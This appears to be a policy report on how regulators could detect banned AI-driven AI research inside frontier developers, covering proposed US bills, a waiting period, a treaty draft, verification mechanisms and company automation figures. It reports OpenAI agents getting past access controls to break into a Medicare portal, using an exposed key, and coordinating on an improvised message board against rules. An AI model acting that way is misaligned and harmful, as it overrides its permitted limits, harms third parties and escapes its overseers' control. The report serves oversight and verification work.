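# Detecting prohibited AI-driven AI development inside frontier developers

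## What has to be detected and why internal use is hard to see

Automated AI R&D is the use of AI systems to do parts of the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Researchers at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, already use the newest models to write code, generate training data and run experiments for their successors. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build stronger AI systems, which then help build even stronger ones. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would ban, delay or cap some of this work. Such a rule means little unless a regulator, an auditor or a treaty body can find out when a developer breaks it, and most of the evidence is on computers that outsiders never see.

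### The stages of AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. It includes coding in design, but coding is easier to follow as a separate stage because AI systems have helped most with it so far.

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new way of filtering training data makes a model better at mathematics. Someone proposes the idea and argues that it deserves computing time ahead of rival ideas. The team then decides what to compare and which result would count as success. Engineers write and debug the filter and the training script. They run the job across many machines and watch for signs of failure, which on a large training run takes rules of thumb and quick interventions. Finally, they plot the results, look for patterns, and usually get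 their next idea from them.

An AI system can contribute at any of these points. It can propose filters and rank them. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. It can write the code or generate the dataset. It can monitor and troubleshoot a training run, though there is little data on how well this works. It can draw the charts and pick out patterns across runs.

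The degree of AI involvement also varies. Code completion is light use, in which a model suggests the next few lines and the researcher accepts or rejects them. An agent, which is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster, can do the whole job of building and testing the filter. With still more AI involvement, the researcher supplies only a question, and agents design the experiment, write the code, launch the runs, read the results and choose what to try next.

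*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the better testimony on current practice, from a closed workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Participants came from frontier developers, government, academia and civil society. One employee of a frontier developer described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which future models train. A machine learning researcher said that on well-chosen tasks a model did in 30 minutes work that would have taken him hours. Developers also use language models at massive scale to filter training data and grade answers, so AI systems are part of the training process even when no researcher is prompting them. Although these are anecdotes from people who chose to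 attend, and the report also cites a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down, they do establish that using AI to develop AI is widespread.

Toner and colleagues define automated AI R&D as any use of AI that speeds up AI progress, and they decline to draw a sharp line between helping a researcher and replacing one. This is reasonable for forecasting but awkward in a rule, because the definition covers code completion as well as a fully autonomous research team. A finished training script may also look much the same whether a person or an agent decided to write it. Inspectors have no obvious moment to wait for either. The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy organisation with a programme on the subject, expects self-improvement to build up through many compounding gains. According to its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, there is still no consensus on which signals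 should trigger closer monitoring.

### Release and internal deployment

When a developer releases a model, outsiders know the release date and can use the model themselves. Users find its faults within days, and independent testers can measure what it does without asking permission for each test. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, whether or not the model is ever released. This use gives outsiders no launch date and no access to the model. It leaves job logs, code histories, transcripts of agents at work and records of computing time, all of which the developer holds.

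Those records can be detailed. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems generate extensive logs and intermediate outputs, which make their work easier to audit than the same work done by a person, and that a company can monitor an agent continuously, which human staff would not tolerate. An inspector's difficulty is therefore mostly getting access to the records and knowing what to ask for.

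The period when a model is available only internally also matters more for research than for other uses. Toner and colleagues found that researchers often start working with new models before the public can. A developer that gains a competitive edge from automated research also has a reason to keep its best model to itself for longer. A rule that applies only from release would miss that whole period.

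Several cases from 2026 show how outsiders learn of such models. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, named "an internal prototype" among the OpenAI models that had accessed the AI platform Hugging Face. In early September Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had found OpenAI agents posting messages to one another on a German wiki. The wiki's moderators had begun deleting the pages in June. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses came to the site, which the researchers took to mean that OpenAI staff had noticed and shut the agents down. Later in September the Australian government disclosed that another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into one of its websites in June.

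In each case the model became public knowledge because it had reached a computer outside its developer. An agent that rewrites a training script inside its developer's own cluster doesn't do that, so the known cases are a skewed sample of internal use and probably leave out most of what a rule on AI research would cover.

### The Medicare portal case

The dates of the Australian break-in show how long a developer can go without knowing what its own systems have done. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model, without the full safeguards of its public products, on research questions that the model was supposed to answer from published statistics. One question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model first tried and failed to get non-public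 data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

This happened on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia). OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in the Australian parliament. On 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, OpenAI emailed the public tip-off mailbox of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff opened it about 36 hours later.

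OpenAI already had logs good enough to reconstruct the break-in two months afterwards, but nobody had read them with this question in mind until August. The company began searching only after the Hugging Face incident in July, and its search covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". By early October, the wider review covered about 50 petabytes of data, used some 7,000 dedicated GPUs (the chips that run AI models) and cost more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. At the hearing covered in that article, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the break-in "might not have been discovered" if the company had not sent its email.

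OpenAI's reading of the logs also changed. In the email of 10 September, it told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. Its public post of 28 September, as IT-Online reproduced it, lists credentials among what the model retrieved. OpenAI could have given the first answer honestly, but an inspector who accepted it would still have been wrong.

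Information can also fail to pass from one team to another. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI acknowledged that in late May one internal team had seen agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules, but the leaders who handled the response in July did not know of the board. If a regulator had asked those leaders in June whether agents were using such a board, they would have said no in good faith.

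This case is not evidence about AI research. The agent was looking up health spending as a training exercise, not designing or training another model, and the case did not depend on whether OpenAI was automating its research. The break-in was also easier to detect in one respect, because the victim of a break-in has its own server logs and a reviewer can search for requests that a website refused and an agent then got around. Prohibited experiments have no outside victim, and their log entries may resemble those of permitted ones. The developer had every reason to look for the break-in but did not find it until August, so a search for unlawful research in the same logs could well take longer.

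### What outsiders cannot see

The delay would matter most if AI progress were speeding up at the time, which is the possibility that worried participants in the CSET workshop. Toner and colleagues call this strategic surprise. AI research would accelerate enormously in secret inside a few companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside them and suddenly had a very large impact. Human oversight would shrink as AI systems did more of the research, and governments would have less time to react to each new capability. Participants disagreed widely about how likely this is, but they broadly agreed that it is possible and warrants preparation now.

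The disagreement is about what happens as more of the work is automated. On one view, the gains compound. A 20% productivity boost becomes tenfold and then a hundredfold as AI systems take over more tasks, and these systems soon overcome the remaining bottlenecks. In a variant of this view, automation spreads just as far, but the returns diminish and capabilities level off early. Others expect tasks that are hard to automate, such as conceiving new research programmes or operating data centres, to limit the overall pace. Still others think human researchers will keep finding new kinds of work that AI systems cannot yet do.

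Toner and colleagues concluded that evidence may not settle the matter in advance, because each camp can explain away a contrary result. If models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, one side can attribute this to a lack of general intelligence and the other to poor software tools that will soon be fixed. They also knew of no benchmarks for the most advanced research skills, such as proposing experiments or directing a research programme, and warned that data on progress in these skills may not appear until shortly before full automation.

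An inspector is in a better position than a forecaster, because whether a developer let agents run experiments that a rule forbids is a fact about the past and doesn't depend on which theory of AI progress is right. However, the facts an inspector would need are largely the ones that Toner and colleagues list as hidden: how large a task staff give to AI systems, how often a person reviews the result, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI systems designed, and how far the best internal model is ahead of the best released one. Outsiders learn these things almost entirely from what companies volunteer, and the transparency laws passed so far do little to change that.

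### Three situations and two kinds of error

Toner and colleagues give several reasons why the information companies volunteer is patchy. Companies have little incentive to spend money collecting it. What they do collect may be commercially sensitive, and they may share it selectively, for instance to support a story that attracts investors. The same causes would affect an inspector, though in a different form, and the situations they lead to are best considered separately.

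One situation is an honest developer with poor records. In November 2025, while splitting up an internal service, OpenAI introduced a faulty setting that stopped part of its audit log for business customers from recording. An unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring that might have caught this, and OpenAI learned of the gap from customers in February 2026. Those logs covered customers' activity rather than research, but a research log could fail in the same way, and there would be no customers to report it. The remedy is more and better records, which the developer has no reason to resist except cost.

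A developer may have accurate records but present them misleadingly to its advantage. It may describe an agent's project as human work because a person approved the final step, or answer a question about "deployed models" as though it covered only released ones. To detect this, an inspector needs the underlying logs or a second source to check the summary against. Misleading reporting and ignorance can be hard to tell apart from outside. OpenAI did not know about the Medicare break-in between June and August. Between August and September it knew but had not told the Australian government because, Kwon said, it wanted to understand more of the facts first. To the government, both periods were part of the same 84 days of silence. There was also no agreed reporting duty to judge that silence against. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes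 OpenAI as saying, after the wiki episode, that the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

The hardest case to detect is an undeclared project run on a computing cluster the inspector does not know about or under an uninformative job label. Better record-keeping at declared sites and careful reading of the developer's reports do not help inspectors find it.

Any inspection method can miss a violation or produce a false positive, which is a flag on a case where no violation took place. The Australian government came close to missing a violation. When it announced the Medicare break-in, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said OpenAI's contacts with three other public websites appeared "entirely normal", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian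 health reporting system, and had tried and failed to get past access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare.

False positives are mainly a problem of scale. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 research jobs in a quarter and ten of them break the rule. A method that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every hundred lawful jobs would produce nine correct flags and about a thousand false alarms. Across a billion jobs, even a method that wrongly flags one in a million would produce about a thousand false alarms. An inspector can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before flagging a job, but will then miss more violations. How much evidence to require depends on what happens after a flag. Many false alarms are tolerable if each leads to a phone call, but very few are if each halts a training run or opens a company's code to outsiders.

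Which error is more likely also depends on the situation. Poor records cause both missed violations and false alarms, since a gap can hide a violation or make an innocent developer look guilty. Slanted reports mostly cause missed violations. A method that relies only on what the developer provides will not flag an undeclared project, so finding one takes evidence from other sources, such as a building's electricity use or an employee who is willing to talk.

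## Four proposed limits and what an inspector would have to observe

The evidence an inspector needs depends on the rule. If a rule requires people to make the decisions in AI research, the inspector needs evidence of who decided what. If it caps computing power, the inspector needs to know how large each training run was. American legislators have proposed rules of both kinds. The head of Anthropic has suggested a waiting period for new models, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, has drafted a treaty.

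None of these proposals is in force. The American ones depend on Congress, which changes hands in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026), and neither majority is large enough to override his veto.

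### Khanna's ban on self-improvement without human input

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, announced the Human Control Over AI Act on 28 September 2026 in a summary given to CNBC. Stan (2026) lists the main terms in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*. The bill would prohibit recursively self-improving models and any model that, on its own initiative, changes its main goals or its containment or shutdown controls. Developers could resume this work only once federal safeguards were in place and a new agency had approved it. The agency would license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors inside every frontier developer would report to it. Employees who disable safeguards or logging, or who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system, would face criminal penalties.

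According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, Khanna wants the ban to cover AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives "without human input". He does not appear to have introduced the bill by early December, so its terms could still change.

To prove a breach, an inspector would have to show that an AI system did the work, that the work improved a model, and that people had little or no part in the decisions. In the previous section's experiment with a new data filter, the agent's transcript would show it writing the filter and launching the test. Benchmark results from before and after would show whether the filter helped. The experiment would have improved a model only if the filter was then used to train one, so the inspector would also have to check the settings for the next model's training run.

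The human part is harder to establish. Suppose agents propose 40 experiments in a week and one researcher approves all of them. If she spent five seconds on each proposal and opened none of the attached plans, the agents were choosing the experiments in practice, whereas she was choosing them if she spent ten minutes on each and rewrote many of the plans. The approval log would list her name beside every job in both cases, so the inspector also needs to see how long she spent on each proposal, what she edited and which version of each plan she saw. The original instruction matters too, because "make the model better at mathematics" leaves far more to the agents than "test this filter at three settings".

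Researchers make decisions in meetings and informal conversations, so an empty log does not prove that nobody decided. An honest developer might therefore be unable to show that its staff were in charge, though interviews with the researchers could fill some of the gaps. A dishonest developer could also add approvals afterwards. Storing approvals on a system that staff cannot edit would make this harder.

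Changes to a model's shutdown or containment controls should be easier to trace. The version history of the configuration files shows what changed and when, and access logs show which account made the change. But an agent may work under an employee's account, so the inspector would have to match the change against the agent's transcript to tell who made it.

Enforcing the penalty for disabling logs would also require an inspector to find out who changed the setting and why. A gap like the one in OpenAI's business audit log could come from a faulty setting or from sabotage.

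### The Sanders-Casar pause on large models

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The legislation was still in committee in November, when Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* appeared. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs in January.

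The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The ban covers artificial superintelligence, which, according to The Standard's summary, the bill defines as AI that outperforms people at most kinds of intellectual work or that could act to destroy or disempower humanity. The bill would also restrict systems that might help build such AI.

The pause would cover advanced AI systems, which the House bill generally defines as those trained using at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had set safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. After that, according to Tom's Guide, companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute such models.

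An inspector can estimate the size of a training run in two ways. For the usual kind of language model, a common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly under the threshold. Another two trillion tokens would put it over.

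The other way to estimate the computation used is to multiply the number of chips by their working speed and their running time. If 10,000 chips each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, they reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. The inspector can check the two estimates against each other, because a developer that understated its token count would also have to explain what its chips were doing for the rest of the month. Developers usually train a model in several stages and may start from an older model, so the inspector also needs to know which runs to count together.

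Modifying a model after training takes much less computation. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, which the 10,000 chips could in principle finish in 15 seconds. An inspector who looked only for large jobs would miss it. A better method is to compute a cryptographic hash of the model's parameters on the first day of the pause and again later. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one parameter changes the code. Comparing hashes would not reveal a modified copy saved under another name, so the inspector also needs a full list of the developer's model files and the models running on its servers. If the bill counts internal use as deployment, the same list would help show whether an unreleased model was in use inside the company.

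The department would still be hiring when the pause began, so its inspectors might have to reconstruct the first months from records developers kept at the time.

Under the permanent ban, an inspector would have to show what the model can do, so compute records would not settle a case. Passing a test can establish that a model has an ability, but a model that fails may still have it. The Standard reports that individuals who recklessly breach certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. To show recklessness, a prosecutor would need messages, minutes or testimony about what a manager knew before approving the run.

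### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an outline for federal legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's), speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. For the speed limit, Amodei suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported in *Anthropic* (2026) that regulators could extend the wait.

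CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei floated two ways to slow the frontier as a whole. One is to limit the computing power that goes to AI research and development. The other is to block the training and deployment of new models until developers have built matching safeguards. He is open to both but prefers pauses in training. He suggested that new legislation could let a federal centre for superintelligence standards decide when a pause is warranted.

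The outline is not yet a bill, but Anthropic is voluntarily trying a shorter wait. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on upcoming models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said the company might lengthen the period over time.

Several critics replied that slowing down is not enough. Amodei had rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Casar responded the same day that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, Common Dreams reported. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety nonprofit CivAI, said that nothing in the outline would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which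 models how quickly AI might advance, objected to judging models case by case. They argued that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so companies could continue dangerous development with official approval.

Gould and Bostock (2026) quantified this objection in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Using the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI acceleration, they estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Both delays are shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wrote in September could greatly reduce the risk. The exact figures depend on that one model's assumptions, but the delay is short for a more general reason: during the wait, researchers keep working with the best AI system already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

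This closeness would also make a breach harder to detect. If two models write similar code, an inspector probably couldn't tell from the code alone which one wrote it. The inspector would need a log that identifies the model that handled each request, and some assurance that the name in the log always referred to the same parameters. Otherwise, a developer could run the new model under the old one's name.

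The inspector must also establish when the wait began. Under Anthropic's version, it starts when training ends. But a developer saves working copies of a model throughout training and could use one before the official end, or might resume training later. The inspector would need the dates when copies were saved and first used, along with the developer's announced completion date. The inspector would also need test results, because Anthropic's wait applies only to models that advance the frontier.

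Other milestones are poor substitutes for the date of first use. A model in limited use could already be helping with research before its full internal deployment. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic had recently delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while testing continued, and had separately paused the general release of new models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company also moved the pre-training of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January.

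Using the new model during the wait would not by itself prove a breach, because the rule forbids only certain tasks. Suppose an agent running the new model fixes a security flaw in the training software, and the fix also makes training faster. An inspector would have to read the instruction, the code change and the project record to judge whether this was security work or research on the next model. The inspector would also need to know when training data was written. If the new model writes practice problems on day 20 and its successor trains on them on day 100, only the writing falls within a 60-day wait. A log of training runs would not show when the problems were written unless the dataset included a record of its origin.

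### The MIRI agreement and its possible violators

In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. No state has signed it. The agreement would bring most of the world's AI chips under monitoring. It would also restrict research likely to advance frontier AI, because better algorithms and data could otherwise make up for the limits on chips. Some research would continue under supervision. Each country would have to prohibit and prevent other research, although the draft doesn't set out penalties in detail.

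Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, asks how governments could check compliance, but leaves open which research they should ban. He considers three kinds of violator. A state might run a secret project with strong security and hidden data centres. An established organisation such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, known to inspectors, highly competent and generally law-abiding, might still break the rules. Rogue academics and other researchers with few resources might continue banned research for ideological reasons, but would probably make slow progress unless they found a new approach to AI.

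Inspectors would have to prove different things in each case. With an established company, they know where to look and must show that a particular experiment belongs to the banned category and took place after the ban began. With a secret state project, they must first show that the project exists and then connect it to the government. A small group of academics may publish its results or organise events, which gives inspectors somewhere to start, but the group may also need very little equipment.

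Scher cites Barnett's study of the algorithmic advances behind the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these advances with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s (a common AI chip) or around 10²¹ operations in total. That is one ten-thousandth of the Sanders-Casar threshold, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a violator who wants a frontier model will eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

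Inspectors could also gather evidence by monitoring researchers. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier development, which is few enough to monitor. He expects a ban to cut effort on such research to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. Automation could undo part of this advantage, since AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, but monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

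### Scher's catalogue of 28 mechanisms

Scher sorts 28 ways to check or support compliance into four groups. Eight are for covert projects, 12 are for declared organisations that pose a high risk, and five check what declared chips are doing. The remaining three would keep research-capable AI systems, algorithms and data from people who should not have them. He notes that those three and two others, public warnings by political leaders and training for researchers, are not verification in the usual sense. That leaves 23 methods that produce evidence, and most of them apply to companies and chips that inspectors already know about.

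Scher ranks the mechanisms within each group but not across groups. For covert projects, whistleblowers come first and sting operations last. For declared organisations, AI-assisted code review comes first, followed by auditors stationed inside the company. Statements signed by several employees come sixth. Keeping records and disclosing them on request is only tenth of the 12, even though the two American bills and Amodei's waiting period would depend heavily on such records. Scher considers record-keeping easier to introduce than resident auditors but weaker as evidence. In the chip group, reviewing training runs for novel methods comes first, ahead of monitoring what people ask models to do. In the last group, preventing the development of AI systems that can automate AI research comes first.

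Scher ranked the options by informally weighing their drawbacks, such as lost privacy and further technical work, against their likely effectiveness. He gives no scores and ran no trials, so the ranking is best read as one specialist's priorities. He left out the options he thought least promising, so a low rank doesn't mean he dismissed an option.

He concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find secret projects. For declared organisations, he thinks automated code review and monitoring of AI use would be best, because software could pass only suspicious cases to a human reviewer. He also singles out the review of training runs. A violator might develop a method on a small hidden cluster and then want to train a model with it on a large, monitored one. Inspectors could recognise the new method then.

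Governments could set up whistleblower channels, interviews and signed statements fairly easily, but most chip monitoring still needs substantial research. Scher warns that some of these mechanisms could also help a government suppress political opponents or legitimate science.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially if AI systems learn to do most AI research before an agreement begins. Until AI systems can do that, a covert project needs human experts as well as chips, and one of those experts might reveal it. After that, the project needs only chips. He is unsure how easily countries could verify the restrictions, and sees grounds for both optimism and pessimism.

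### Rules, facts and records

The developer would hold most of the records below, so an inspector would also need some way to check that they are complete.

| Rule | Fact to prove | Record that would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Khanna: no self-improvement without human input | An AI system's work improved a model | Agent transcripts, experiment results, settings of the next training run |
| Khanna: no self-improvement without human input | People had little or no part in the decisions | Original instructions, approval logs with times and edits, interviews |
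| Khanna: no model may change its own shutdown or containment controls | An agent made the change on its own | Configuration history, access logs, agent transcripts |
| Sanders-Casar: no training of covered systems during the pause | The runs behind one model total at least 10²⁵ operations | Parameter and token counts, chip numbers and running times, list of parent models |
| Sanders-Casar: no modification during the pause | The parameters of a covered system changed after the pause began | Dated hashes, inventory of model files, fine-tuning logs |
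| Sanders-Casar: no deployment of unreleased systems during the pause | An unreleased covered system went into use | Server logs, release records, list of running models |
| Sanders-Casar: no superintelligence | The model has the abilities in the legal definition | Results of capability tests |
| Amodei: 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successor | Training ended on a given date, and first use in research came too soon | Training logs, dates of saved copies, request logs that identify the model |
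| Amodei: 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successor | The task was research on a future model | Agent instructions, code changes, project records, dated origin of training data |
| MIRI: no banned research at declared organisations | A particular experiment used or developed a banned method | Research plans, code, experiment logs, training scripts |
| MIRI: no secret projects | The project exists, and a known person, group or state runs it | Testimony, intelligence reports, chip purchases and rentals, files from searches |

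## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish about AI's share of their research

In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published measurements of how much of their research AI systems now do. No law required this, and each company chose what to count. Google has given a figure for the share of its code that AI writes. A regulator enforcing one of the proposed limits would probably start from numbers like these, so it matters how the companies arrive at them and whether an outsider could check them.

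### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic published a prototype of its index on 17 September. The scale comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks that make up AI research, such as monitoring a training run, and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI systems automate it. At level 2, AI speeds up parts of a task, but a person mostly drives the work and reviews everything. At level 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4, called "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Level 5 means little or no human involvement. Anthropic calls the levels AL0 to AL5.

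Anthropic applies the scale by having its Claude models rate its work from internal records, including Slack messages and other documents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The share of measured work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or AL4, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3. Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5.

A share like this depends on how much weight each piece of work gets. Suppose in one month Claude leads ten bug fixes of two hours each, and a researcher spends 160 hours designing one experiment. Claude has led 91% of the tasks, but they account for only 11% of the hours. A regulator would have to set fixed weights before comparing two companies, or the same company in two years.

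The ratings can also be wrong. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". If Claude really led 20% of the work, and the rater put one item in ten on the wrong side of the line between AL3 and AL4, the index would read 26%. The February figure is some reassurance, because a rater with that error rate would have reported about 10% even if Claude had led nothing. But agents did less in February, so there were probably fewer borderline cases to misclassify.

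Gaps in the records could make the figure too high or too low. A researcher may write on Slack that Claude ran a set of tests overnight, or may stop mentioning such runs once they become routine.

For Khanna's ban, the boundary between AL4 and AL5 matters most, because a person still approves AL4 work. Cursory approvals could be enough to keep work formally at AL4. For Amodei's waiting period, a regulator needs to know which model did the work, which a single percentage for "Claude" doesn't show.

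### OpenAI's figures on its researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) relies mostly on usage logs. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on coding agents, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, describes the median on OpenAI's chart as rising from about $50 in April to $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August. He guesses the last jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, some of the increase could reflect a higher price per token rather than more work. OpenAI does not break the spending down by model.

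OpenAI also compares its agents' running time with human working time. In mid-August its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, whereas before June the ratio was below one. An agent that watches a training run for six hours may add six hours to the total, however little it does. The ratio therefore doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI has gained the equivalent of three additional researchers for each human one, although it may sound that way, as Jungco (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

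The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, in data going back to January 2025. It rose along with use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company notes that its computing power had also grown significantly. More computing power would allow more experiments even without agents.

OpenAI had an AI classifier review past sessions to find out whether agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. It grouped tasks by how long a person would need for them and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people still had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This intervention rate is more useful to a regulator than the spending figures because it bears on how much people steer the work, but it does not distinguish a small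 correction from a complete redesign.

OpenAI also used Epoch AI's task list to sort the text its agents produced. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and run monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text. This is only weak evidence that people make the plans, because an instruction such as "Run the second experiment next" is five words long, while the code for that experiment may run to thousands of lines. Agents could choose most of the experiments and planning would still account for very little of the text.

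The report leaves out several things an inspector would want. It doesn't estimate how much faster OpenAI's research is going overall, though the company expects overall progress to lag behind the individual measures. It also doesn't give the number of experiments agents proposed or the time people spent reviewing them. "Researcher" covers everyone in the research organisation, including project managers and infrastructure staff, and the data cover most agent use but not all of it.

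OpenAI's account of its restrictions on Astra comes closer to what a regulator would need. On 7 August the company restricted work on Astra because of its possible cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI can therefore already track which class of model is using its chips from week to week. The episode also suggests a limit on one model may mostly shift work to other models.

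### Shares of code written by AI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared codebase) in May 2026. Google put its own share at 75% in April. These figures do not show that Anthropic had automated slightly more of its research than Google had.

One reason is that the companies write different software. Google maintains a search engine, a phone operating system and an office suite, so most of its code has little to do with AI research. Anthropic's merged code also includes more than research. A researcher's throwaway script for one experiment may never be merged, and a prohibited experiment could consist largely of such scripts.

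The reported share also depends on how the company counts. Suppose a model writes 100 lines and an engineer deletes 40 of them and rewrites another 20. The model wrote 40 of the 60 lines that remain, or 67%. It wrote 100 of the 120 lines that anyone wrote along the way, or 83%. If the company counts every change that a model helped with, the share is 100%. All three methods require the company to know who wrote each line, which is often hard to establish afterwards.

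### Code output and research progress

By the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer was merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The State of AI reported that the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that human review of code has become the bottleneck, which Anthropic considers a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

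Under Amdahl's law, if a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. If coding takes up 40% of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the researcher works about 1.5 times as fast overall. Even if coding took no time at all, the researcher would work only about 1.7 times as fast.

Some of the extra code may also have little value. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in an October 2025 post that engineers whose AI tools wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, partly because these tools make low-value code easy to produce. In a 2026 study of software development, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. Releases are finished products, though they are not research results.

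The best evidence on research itself comes from Anthropic. The company said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production codebases by then.

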